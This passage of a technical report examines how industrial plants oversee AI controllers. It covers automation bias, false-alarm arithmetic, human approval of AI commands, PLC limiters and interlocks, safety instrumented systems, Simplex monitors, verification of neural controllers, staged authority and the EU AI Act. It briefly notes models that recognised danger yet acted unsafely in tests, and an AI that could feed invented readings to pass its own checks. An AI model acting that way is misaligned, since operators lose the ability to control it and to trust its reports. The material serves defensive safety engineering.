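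Motivation seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Among the nine, the studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of bias. Plant operators have a lot at stake, so they may be less biased than the online workers, at least when they have time to read the AI's advice.

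Screen design also affects whether operators correct the AI. In a randomised experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An HMI on which approval takes one click and rejection requires a written reason will therefore make operators more likely to approve. Requiring a short reason for both would remove the difference in effort, though it would slow operators down.

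### A control-room experiment

None of those experiments took place in a control room. Amazu and colleagues tested AI support on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. One group had no special support. A second had alarm prioritisation, which filters out non-critical alarms, and a third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

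Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and its backup started slowly. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the field made repairs.

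The fairest measure of the AI's contribution is the comparison between the third and fourth groups, with 21 people in each. In the two simpler faults, the group with AI reacted sooner and recovered the plant faster, and these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the group with AI acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly change the share of participants who failed the task in any of the three faults, but with groups this small, only a large change would have shown up.

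Alarm prioritisation, which needs no AI, was the only form of support followed by significantly fewer failures in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence because Amazu and colleagues made nearly 100 comparisons, and about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone.

The experiment shows that AI can help an operator understand a simple fault quickly. It doesn't show how much time the AI saved, since the published results include p-values but not effect sizes. It also can't show whether operators would have followed the AI when it was wrong, because no group received deliberately wrong advice. Experienced operators might gain less from the AI than students did, or might be better at ignoring its mistakes.

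Companies have little basis for judging whether their own AI helps. Dispatchers in German grid control rooms have assistance systems, but *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* reports that no standard method exists for evaluating how well these systems work. It also cites a 2024 survey in which about 45% of employees in energy supply said their stress had increased over the previous two years.

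### When 99 alarms in 100 are false

Operators who supervise AI depend on alarms, including alarms that an AI detector raises. A detector can look excellent in a test and still produce mostly false alarms, because real faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 intervals. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals. Over a million intervals, the numbers are:

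- 100 intervals contain a fault, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 intervals are normal, and 1% of them, or 9,999, produce a false alarm.
- The operator receives 99 + 9,999 = 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real.

The share of real alarms is 99 / 10,098, or about 1 in 100. In general, if p is the probability of a fault in an interval, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

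share of real alarms = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The false-alarm rate has far more influence on this share than the detection rate does:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per million intervals | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10,098 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,099 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 199 | 50% |

A plant can get close to the last row by combining two detectors as accurate as the original and sounding an alarm only when both detect a problem. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, while the detection rate falls only to about 98%. But two detectors that rely on the same faulty sensor will make the same mistake, so they should use different measurements.

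If each interval lasts a minute, 10,000 intervals are about a week, so the original detector would give the operator one real alarm and 100 false ones every week. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 17 hours. An operator who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every fault.

Few operators would neglect every alarm, but one who properly investigates only three in ten reduces the 99% detection rate to about 30% (0.99 × 0.3). This neglect is also hard to see in the log, where an acknowledgment looks the same whether the operator checked the alarm carefully or only wanted to stop the noise.

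Studies of people who work with alarms support this concern. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* describes how frequent false alarms can cause nuclear plant operators to overlook critical ones. It also cites research in which operators under a heavier alarm load varied more in how they carried out a task. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, all 14 staff interviewed about a heart and lung intensive care unit raised alarm fatigue. One estimated that about 85% of the alarms were false. At that rate, about one alarm in seven would be real, a far higher share than in the example.

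### Why plants make little use of AI detection

*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports on 18 semi-structured interviews with people who help protect control systems about why AI-based attack detection is uncommon in plants. The interviewees included engineers, vendors and consultants, according to a poster by Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024).

The practitioners raise alarms when they detect anomalies, coordinate the operators' response, and analyse data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggle with the work after detection, particularly diagnosing the cause of an alarm. A new detector doesn't solve that problem and may add to the alarms waiting for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore propose AI tools that support diagnosis and other tasks that follow detection. Such tools would need to be considerably more reliable than the attribution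 methods tried on water testbeds.

The interviews also revealed barriers that better algorithms can't remove. Some plants collect too little data, and practitioners don't much trust vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a tool works. The operators at Yokkaichi did something similar when they entered the AI's proposed valve positions by hand before it took control.

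Eighteen interviews can reveal such barriers but not how common each one is. For detection in general, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) cites the 2026 SANS survey, in which dedicated OT detection platforms found 38% of incidents and human operators noticed 20%. Operators therefore still help detect incidents, and a company that cuts control-room staff after buying a detection platform may lose some of what it gains. Budget was the most common obstacle to better monitoring, cited by 43% of respondents.

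### Taking over from the AI

An operator who notices a problem in time still has to solve it. Taking over works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until damage

In the acetone simulations described earlier, one pump failure shut the plant down after about seven minutes, and detecting the fault took two. That left an operator about five minutes to understand the situation and act. Bainbridge noted that process operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who needed 15 minutes would be about ten minutes too late.

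Operators have more time to intervene when a process is slow. Braham, Minnesota, could wait a couple of hours for manual control of its pump because it had a storage tank. Before relying on an operator, a plant could work out how long it can wait for manual control after each kind of failure. Processes that are too fast for an operator need an automatic response.

Direct evidence on skill loss among operators who work with AI is weak. The best clue from a real plant is that Veolia works whose AI was inactive used more electricity, but deliberate shutdowns may explain much of the difference. Those works also fall back on automatic threshold control. At Yokkaichi, an operator has to set two valves by hand when the AI is not in control, so a loss of skill would matter much more there.

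Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A plant could similarly switch its AI off on a schedule. This would reduce efficiency slightly, and the production department might object, but the plant would find out whether its operators can still control the process by hand. Simulators remain necessary for practising responses to dangerous faults, which nobody should create deliberately in a real plant.

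### Could the plant run by hand for two days?

After a serious cyberattack, operators may lose the AI and the SCADA system together. According to a SANS (2026) survey of 696 industrial security professionals, only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

The survey asked whether critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without centralised SCADA or DCS control. Of the respondents, 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. Among those who gave a definite answer, one in four said they were fully capable.

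The 15% is a self-assessment, not a test result, and the question was not about AI. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, including some that sell monitoring tools. The large share who did not know is also ambiguous. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but in the previous year's survey, the four most common job titles were all in security (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). Some respondents may not have known what their colleagues on the plant floor could do. That would still be a problem in an emergency, but it would not mean that the plant couldn't be run manually.

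No trend is available for this figure because the 2025 survey did not include the question. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two results are compatible, because a plan for reduced operation might keep half the pumps running for an afternoon, which is much easier than maintaining full production for more than two days.

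Security leaders were more optimistic when SANS asked them, in a separate survey, what would happen if attackers fully compromised the company's business IT. Every leader who answered expected production to continue, 38% of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. These answers are consistent with the practitioners', because a plant may lose its office computers while its SCADA system still works. SANS doesn't state how many leaders took part. Only 14% reported routine technical checks, such as searching the control systems for intruders, so their confidence was based on little testing.

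### Drills and staffing

Most organisations rarely test their resilience plans. In the 2026 survey, 29% did so at least once a year and 16% had never formally done so. The 2025 results were almost the same, at 32% and 16%. In 2025, only about a third tested or simulated recovering their OT systems.

The people who would have to run the plant are often missing from the exercises. Security leaders told SANS that company IT security staff must attend 83% of their discussion-based drills, while plant managers and frontline engineers and operators must attend only 58%. Participants in such a drill may discover that two departments each expected the other to call the vendor, but they need a practical exercise at the plant to discover that a hand valve has seized or that nobody on the night shift knows how far to open it.

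Of the organisations that test every year and fully include their control systems in continuity planning, 46% believed they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These recovery times are also estimates, and Hinton cites research by the data security company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

Christopher found that organisations that felt fully prepared in 2025 were 66% more likely to involve field technicians in exercises, although a highlighted box in the same report gives the ratio as seven to one. Neither figure proves that involving technicians improves preparation, since a well-funded company can afford both. Involving them is cheap to try, though, and SANS recommends a discussion-based exercise led by engineers every quarter.

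Manual operation also takes a lot of people. For example, a water company might have ten unstaffed pumping stations, which two operators normally supervise from a control room. Running the stations by hand for 48 hours requires someone at each one around the clock, or 40 shifts of 12 hours. If each person works one shift a day, the company needs 20 people at the stations, while its control room normally needs four people for the same period. A company that has reduced its staff because of automation may have too few people to run by hand, even if it knows exactly how.

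Having enough staff isn't sufficient either, because the response to an incident can depend on one or two people. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk, and only 5% reported no such dependence. Companies can reduce the risk by recording what those people know and having others lead drills while the experts watch.

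### Should a person approve every action?

An operator who must approve an AI's commands may know something the AI doesn't. One who has just heard a noisy bearing in a blower can reject a command to speed it up, even if every reading looks normal. Operators can also catch dangers that the AI recognises but doesn't act on. In most of the unsafe episodes in Alt's tests, a person who read the model's warning could have stopped the action. Approval also leaves a record of who authorised a command, and some laws require human oversight.

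Critics object that human approval is only nominal when the AI works at machine speed. If an AI proposes a new setpoint every ten minutes, it makes 144 proposals a day. An operator with half an hour a day to review them has 12.5 seconds for each one. If 99% of the proposals are sound, the operator has a reason to stop reading them, as with false alarms, because approving everything is right 99 times out of 100. The approval then does some harm, because an auditor who sees a name beside a command may assume that somebody checked it, and the operator may be blamed for a decision they had no real chance to judge.

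A plant can measure whether its operators check the AI's proposals before approving them. The control system already records many of the operators' actions, although Amazu and colleagues note that companies rarely analyse those records. A median approval time of two seconds would suggest that operators aren't checking properly. The plant can also mix deliberately wrong proposals into simulator sessions and count how many the operators reject. If they reject all 20 in a trial, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so one good session isn't enough.

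Supporters of human control can reply that people should approve the limits within which the AI acts, and any irreversible action. At the invented works, an engineer might allow the AI to keep the oxygen setpoint between 1.5 and 2.5 and to change it by at most 0.1 at a time. If only two requests a day fall outside those limits, the operator has 15 minutes for each instead of 12.5 seconds. The AI would also need approval to release a tank into the river or restart a unit after an emergency stop. A safety shutdown system must not wait for approval, because delay is then the greater danger.

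This seems the better arrangement for closed-loop AI, provided that people approve the limits carefully. In the 03:10 example, an engineer had approved the relaxed ammonium limit that contributed to the breach. Unlike an operator at 03:10, an engineer who sets a limit has time to test it on past storms and failed sensors, but still has to run those tests.

Irreversible actions can also be hard to identify. Lowering the oxygen setpoint by 0.1 is easy to reverse, but ten such cuts in a row would take it from 2.0 to 1.0, and bacteria that are short of oxygen for long enough may take days to recover. Limits therefore have to cover the total change and how long it lasts, as well as the size of each step.

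Approvals can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit an agent's permissions if the system checks them only at start-up and keeps relying on the old decision. A manager's approval of closed-loop operation can also become outdated when a new factory connects to the sewer or the vendor retrains the model. The treatment works could make each approval expire after six months, or as soon as the model version changes, and return to conventional control until someone renews it.

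## Which engineering limits hold when the AI is wrong?

The most dependable limits run in simple equipment that the AI can't change, and they use measurements that don't share the AI's faults. They work even when no operator is watching. But every limit rests on assumptions, and one wrong assumption can make both the AI and its safeguard fail.

### Limits on value and rate of change

The simplest safeguard is a limiter, a few lines of PLC logic that correct each requested setpoint before the control loop uses it. Suppose the invented wastewater works allows oxygen setpoints from 1.5 to 3.0 mg per litre and a change of at most 0.2 per step, with one step every ten minutes. The setpoint is 2.0 when the AI requests 0.8, and the AI repeats this request at every step:

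| Step | AI's request | After the limit on change | After the limit on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The setpoint stays at 1.5 from then on, however often the AI outputs a lower value. The plant should raise an alarm when the AI's output differs a lot from the corrected value. Otherwise the limiter could hide a fault in the AI for months.

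Du and Chan want a language model's outputs to pass through a filter of this kind before they reach the equipment. Their stability argument requires an upper bound on the model's error, and the limiter provides one. If the limiter keeps setpoints between 1.5 and 3.0, a setpoint can be wrong by at most 1.5, which changes the blower speed by at most 37.5 percentage points under the earlier blower rule.

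A setpoint inside the range can still be wrong for the conditions. The limiter accepts 1.5 both on a quiet night and just before a heavy load arrives. The limiter can also delay a correct decision. If the AI predicts that load and tries to raise the setpoint from 1.5 to 3.0, the change takes eight steps and more than an hour. Too little air is the greater danger here, so the engineers might allow increases of 0.5 per step and keep the limit of 0.2 for decreases.

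### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the oxygen sensor reads 1.0 mg per litre too high. If the AI requests a setpoint of 1.5, the control loop adjusts the air until the sensor shows 1.5, but the tank then holds only 0.5. The limiter does not correct this because it restricts only the setpoint that the AI sends. That setpoint was within the allowed range, and the change was small enough to pass.

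A second sensor can reveal the error. If it shows 0.5 while the first shows 1.5, the PLC can't determine which is right, but it can raise an alarm and use the lower reading, which at worst wastes some air. With three sensors, the PLC can use the middle value, so one bad sensor no longer matters. For readings of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the middle value is 0.6.

Three sensors of the same model may all foul in the same way, especially if the same crew cleans them on the same day, so a different kind of measurement is better evidence. Rising ammonium at the outlet, or an airflow far below normal for the load, would suggest the oxygen reading is false. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including human senses.

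### Interlocks

Unlike a fixed range, an interlock can take account of the plant's condition. At the works, one interlock might stop the blower from starting while its outlet valve is closed, and another might reject any setpoint below 2.0 while the ammonium sensor has a fault flag. Interlocks can therefore handle commands that are safe in one machine state but unsafe in another, like those in the light-curtain tests.

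An engineering limit has to be enforced in the PLC or the hardware, because a language model may break a rule that exists only in its instructions. The AI's account also must not have permission to change or bypass the limit. Maintenance staff sometimes need to bypass interlocks, for example to test a motor, and may forget to restore them. A bypass that expires after one shift and shows on the HMI until then reduces this risk.

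Interlock logic can also contain mistakes. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes a PLC program that keeps people out of areas exposed to radiation at the FAIR particle accelerator in Germany. The program had too many possible configurations to test them all. GSI, which operates the accelerator, wrote the requirements, one team at the research centre CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it mathematically. The verifiers found discrepancies between the program and its requirements, and the developers corrected them. This happened in a program that involved no AI and was there to protect lives, so being old and conventional doesn't guarantee that a plant's own interlocks are correct.

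### The arithmetic of an independent safety system

If the limits and interlocks fail, the safety instrumented system (SIS) should still bring the process to a safe state. Suppose the works has a digester, a closed tank in which bacteria turn sludge into flammable gas, and the AI also controls how fast sludge enters it. If the gas pressure gets too high, the SIS stops the feed and sends the gas to a flare. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If demands and SIS failures are independent,

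accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the SIS fails on a demand

| Situation | Demands per year | Failure probability | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| AI causes more demands | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| AI causes fewer demands | 0.05 | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 |
| More demands, better SIS | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |

The AI in the second row makes an accident ten times as likely, from one in 1,000 years on average to one in 100, with the same safety system. An unchanged SIS is therefore poor evidence that a new controller is safe. The plant also needs to estimate the demand rate and then count real demands. At the old rate of 0.1 a year, the probability of two or more demands in one year is about 0.5%, so two in the AI's first year would be a strong reason to turn it off and investigate, even if the SIS worked both times.

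The multiplication breaks down if the same fault can cause a demand and disable the SIS. A shared pressure sensor that reads too low would do both. Suppose 1% of demands start with such a fault, and the SIS always fails on those. The accident rate before the AI is then

0.1 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.002

which is twice the original figure. If shared faults cause 10% of demands, the rate is about 0.011, or eleven times the original. A more reliable SIS would hardly help, because almost all of these accidents come from the shared fault. The works should instead give the SIS its own sensor, power supply and logic, and no connection through which the AI could write to it.

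*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) points out that a majority vote among identical copies of a program can't remove design errors, because every copy contains the same ones. Voting also complicates upgrades. If a plant upgrades one computer out of three, the two old ones outvote it, and if it upgrades two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output gets the majority.

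*GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern of this kind is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use diverse designs. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), such shared faults are also common in learned components. For example, three copies of one forecast model would all make the same underestimate on an unusual night.

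CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. That advice would keep them out of safety instrumented systems altogether.

### Switching to a simpler controller

An SIS usually protects the plant by shutting something down, which reduces production. The Simplex design is meant to avoid this by handing control to a simpler controller before the SIS has to act. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the process but has no safety guarantee, a safe controller that is simple enough to trust, and a monitor that switches between them.

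Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design to let plants upgrade control software without stopping. They describe a factory where researchers had improved a product's yield on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change. The last attempt to modify the PLC code had halted the process, and the technician who wrote the code had left. With Simplex, a plant can try new software because the old version takes over if the new one misbehaves.

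The two controllers don't have to behave alike, as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues give the analogy of an oxygen mask, which is much worse than a pressurised cabin but still keeps the passengers alive.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the bacteria at the works tolerate oxygen down to 0.5 mg per litre. Under the heaviest load, oxygen falls by 0.1 per minute. The monitor checks it every two minutes, and the blowers need another five to reverse the fall. The monitor then has to switch at

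0.5 + 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 1.2

If it waited until 0.6, the safe controller would do the right thing too late.

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) derived mathematically when to switch from a neural network to a conventional controller in a small power grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The neural network controlled the voltage of the solar installation. The researchers constructed a function h that is positive only in recoverable states, meaning those from which the conventional controller can keep the voltage within 3% of its target. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a monitor predicts h one step ahead, assuming the neural network's command takes effect, and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the conventional controller if the result is zero or less, or if the grid is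 too close to the edge of the range in which the error estimate is valid. The researchers proved that this keeps the grid safe if it starts in a recoverable state.

The researchers tested the switch with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 simulated runs, the monitor switched about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit. In separate runs, the neural network reached the target voltage 29–34% faster than the conventional controller. The monitor never switched in those runs, so it did not reduce performance.

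The proof depends on a mathematical model of the grid. The model's voltages differed from those of a detailed simulator by 0.12% or less on average, but nobody tested the system on a physical grid. The study also left out runs in which the battery switched between charging and discharging.

A wastewater process is much harder to model that precisely. If a new factory makes the oxygen fall by 0.2 per minute, the works has to switch at 1.9, and a monitor set to 1.2 will act too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes that the monitor also check whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. The monitor also needs its own measurement, because if it uses the sensor that reads 1.0 too high, it will switch at a true level of 0.2.

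### What can engineers prove about a neural controller?

Engineers would have less need for a second controller if they could prove that the AI itself was safe, and for small systems they now can, within limits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can prove that a process under neural control settles at its target or never leaves a safe region. The software can also calculate bounds on the states that the process could reach.

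A proof that a process will settle at its target usually relies on a Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from the target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling as the process moves. Suppose a controller reduces an oxygen error x to 0.8x at each step. The function V = x² then falls to 0.64x², so the error must shrink towards zero from any starting point.

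With a neural network, the next error is a far more complicated function of the current one, and testing a million values would still leave the values in between unchecked. The software instead calculates guaranteed bounds for whole ranges. For errors between 0.1 and 1.0, it might find that V changes by between −0.9 and +0.1. That doesn't prove V falls, because the bounds allow it to rise. The software then splits the range in two and recalculates. If the upper bounds for the two halves are −0.02 and −0.05, V always falls and the proof is complete for that range.

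*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest tools, which trains a Lyapunov function, checks it and retrains it on any counterexamples until the proof succeeds. The table gives the average time for the whole procedure.

| System | Variables in its state | Neural controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 neurons | 11 seconds |
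| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 neurons | 53 minutes |
| Spread of an epidemic | 10 | None | 77 seconds |

Only one of the four tools in the comparison produced a valid proof for the robot arm, and that proof covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target position. Other recent examples are of similar size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a numerical test to certify a controller that holds a levitated iron ball at a set height.

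Industrial controllers are much larger. The AI on the butadiene unit at Kawasaki reads 363 sensors. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that the worst-case difficulty of their task grows exponentially. For example, a crude method that divides each variable into ten intervals produces 100 combinations for two variables, 10,000 for four and 100 billion billion for 20. The new tools are far more efficient, but they haven't eliminated the exponential growth.

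The proofs also assume that the equations describing the process are correct. Yarbrough and colleagues use exact equations, which engineers have for a pendulum but not for a tank of bacteria. A stability test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a simplified drone with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof applies directly only to the approximation.

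Li and colleagues' method can allow for disturbances up to a stated size, but a proof that allows for sensor errors of up to 0.2 would not cover a sensor that reads 1.0 too high. Retraining the network also changes the function that the engineers verified, so they have to repeat the proof.

The limiter is much easier for a plant to verify than the AI. Its few lines of logic can guarantee that the setpoint sent to the control loop always lies between 1.5 and 3.0, regardless of the AI's size or what it requests.

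### When the AI stops or has to stop

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds for returning to conventional control and to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures. The threshold at the works might be a forecast error above 20% for three hours, or five requests outside the limits in one night.

If the AI stops without warning, its last setpoint stays in force. A watchdog timer can return the setpoint to 2.0 if no valid message arrives for 20 minutes. A frozen program can keep the timer from triggering by sending the same number repeatedly, so each message should include the time of the newest sensor reading used to calculate the setpoint. The PLC can then reject a setpoint based on old data.

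Manual control comes after conventional automation in this sequence. An operator who takes over needs one switch that cuts off all the AI's commands, including any still queued. Otherwise, a delayed command could undo the operator's first correction.

### Checking a proposal before it takes effect

A limiter can't judge a proposal such as "stop feeding the digester and open valve 12". Such a proposal needs a check against the plant's rules and its current state. *ADMITBench*, released in August 2026, sets out a way to test AI advice like this. The AI has to submit a structured record of its proposed action, the evidence for it, its authority and a way to reverse the action. The record then has to pass five gates:

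1. The record is complete and fits the description of the plant.
2. The evidence is available, valid and consistent with the plant's state.
3. The AI has understood the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or has passed the decision to someone else.
4. The AI's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action.
5. The physical consequences stay acceptable over a fixed period.

Fixed rules and a process model determine the result, without a second language model as judge. Only a proposal that passes every gate gets a score, so a large energy saving can't make up for invalid evidence. Physical consequences count for 30% of the score and usefulness for 20%. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority.

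The AI can't choose the period in the fifth gate. This matters in the 03:10 example because a lower oxygen setpoint would look harmless for the first ten minutes but breach the permit by 06:00.

The framework is a test method, and it was released without results for any model. It covers two plants, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and the same team wrote the rules for both. A wrong rule or a poor process model would produce a wrong verdict every time, so other engineers have to review both the rules and the process models.

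A plant could place similar checks between a live AI and its equipment. Taukoor and colleagues stress that the machine state and the rules must then come from validated sources. If the AI supplies the readings used to check its own proposal, an invented reading could let an unsafe action pass.

### Running the AI without authority

Before the AI controls anything, the plant can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and software records its proposals without carrying them out. Engineers can then compare the proposals with what the operators and the existing controls did. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing the AI first on equipment built for that purpose, and moving it to the production system only after sufficient tests there.

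A week's trial without a dangerous proposal doesn't show that such proposals are rare. At one proposal every ten minutes, the AI makes 1,008 in a week. If none is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,008, or three a week, at 95% confidence. To show that the AI makes fewer than one dangerous proposal a year, the works would need about three years without one. Both estimates assume that the proposals are independent and that conditions during the trial are typical, but a trial in a dry summer would include few storms.

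Shadow mode also can't show how the process would respond to the AI's proposals. If the AI proposes 1.5 and the works stays at 2.0, nobody learns what 1.5 would have done to the bacteria, or what the AI would have proposed next. To learn this, engineers need a simulator and then a cautious trial on the real process.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a formal rule for deciding whether to approve a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A plant would approve the controller only if the probability of approving an unsafe one is below a chosen level, and would otherwise stay with conventional control. The paper argues that such controllers are still rare in process plants because this kind of certification has been missing.

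### Widening authority in stages

*ADMITBench* distinguishes three levels of authority: advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous. The works could use similar levels as stages:

| Stage | What the AI may do | What the works needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nothing; software records its proposals | Three months of data, including a storm, with every bad proposal explained |
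| Advisory | Recommend setpoints that an operator enters | Reasons for the advice that operators rejected |
| Narrow closed loop | Set 1.8 to 2.2 during the day shift | Three months without a fallback caused by the AI, and a successful test of the fallback |
| Wide closed loop | Set 1.5 to 3.0 at any hour | None, but the works keeps checking |

The operators at Yokkaichi went through a similar advisory stage before the AI took over their two valves. Each stage provides evidence mainly about the conditions it covered. Three good months between 1.8 and 2.2 are weak evidence of how the bacteria cope at 1.5, so the works should lower the limit gradually.

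The AI's authority should shrink automatically when conditions get worse. A sensor fault could return it to the narrow range, for example. *ADMITBench*'s rules allow authority to narrow during an abnormal event, but they don't allow a request from the model to expand it.

Plants can relax some safeguards as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up. Sha and colleagues expected plants to surround new software with extra checks and remove some as the risk fell. But the SIS should stay as it is, because a good record in ordinary conditions doesn't show what the AI will do in a rare emergency.

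### What the limits cost

Tight limits remove some of the benefit that justified the AI. Suppose each cut of 0.1 in the oxygen setpoint saves 1% of the aeration electricity. If the AI would choose 1.6 on average instead of 2.0, it would save 4%. With a lower limit of 1.8, it can save at most 2%. If the limit is there only because nobody has tested lower values, more testing could recover the difference.

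Time spent on the fallback also costs money. At the Veolia works, interruptions cut the electricity saving by almost half, which shows how much a plant can lose if its AI is often off. That figure covers interruptions of all kinds, so it doesn't measure the cost of safety limits.

Simplex has a similar drawback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the high-performance controller can operate only within the region proven safe. A cautious proof makes that region small, so the monitor switches to a safe controller when there is no real danger. They give a mobile robot several safe controllers and recalculate the region as conditions change, so that the robot can use more of its range. Engineers then have to verify a more complicated safeguard.

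Safety filters, which correct each command instead of switching controllers, can make a system jump back and forth between commands. Simplex can also switch too often if the AI regains control as soon as conditions improve. Damare and colleagues' monitor returns control only when the grid is likely to stay safe for several steps. The works could switch away from the AI at 1.2 and switch back only after 30 minutes above 1.6.

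Fallbacks also decay when nobody uses them. A valve that the SIS needs once in ten years can seize without anyone noticing. If hidden faults of this kind occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and a test finds and repairs them, the average probability that the SIS fails on a demand is roughly

fault rate × time between tests / 2

With a test every year, this gives 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, the 1 in 100 used above. If the plant tests only every three years, the probability rises to 0.03. If an AI also raises demands from 0.1 to 1 a year, the expected accidents rise from 0.001 to 0.03 a year, a thirtyfold increase.

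Conventional control settings can also go out of date. The fixed oxygen target of 2.0 may have been right when the works installed the AI. If a dairy has since connected to the sewer and the AI has adjusted to the heavier load, the old target may now be too low, and the staff will find out only when the AI fails. The Veolia works are less exposed to this because frequent interruptions give their staff practice with conventional control.

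A works with a more reliable AI has to schedule practice at running on conventional control. Doing so one day a month would lose about 3% of the AI's savings. Some of those days should be wet, since a fallback that works in dry weather may not cope with a storm.

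## What do regulators and standards require?

Few laws in force in December 2026 deal specifically with AI in industrial plants. Inspectors rely mostly on older rules about safety, security and changes to equipment, which apply to a closed-loop optimiser much as they do to other control software. The European Union has adopted AI-specific requirements for logging and human oversight that cover some of these systems, but plants and vendors don't have to meet them until December 2027.

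A plant must obey the laws that cover it, but it has to follow a technical standard only if a law, permit or contract refers to that standard. Government guidance is voluntary, though a regulator or court may use it to judge whether a plant took reasonable care.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the vendor, and on the deployer, which here is the company that runs the plant. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

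Much therefore depends on the definition of "safety component", which the EU changed this year. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, says in its preamble that the old definition was unclear and risked covering too many systems. AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or user assistance has no safety function.

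A model that detects dangerous pressure in a gas main and closes a valve would probably qualify, but an aeration controller sold to save electricity probably would not. Treating sewage is also arguably not part of "the supply of water". A test based on the provider's declared purpose can miss risks from AI outside the safety system. In the digester example, such an AI made accidents ten times as likely by causing more demands on that system.

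For systems that do count as high-risk, the main duties are:

| Subject | Provider | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Build in automatic logging for the system's lifetime; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
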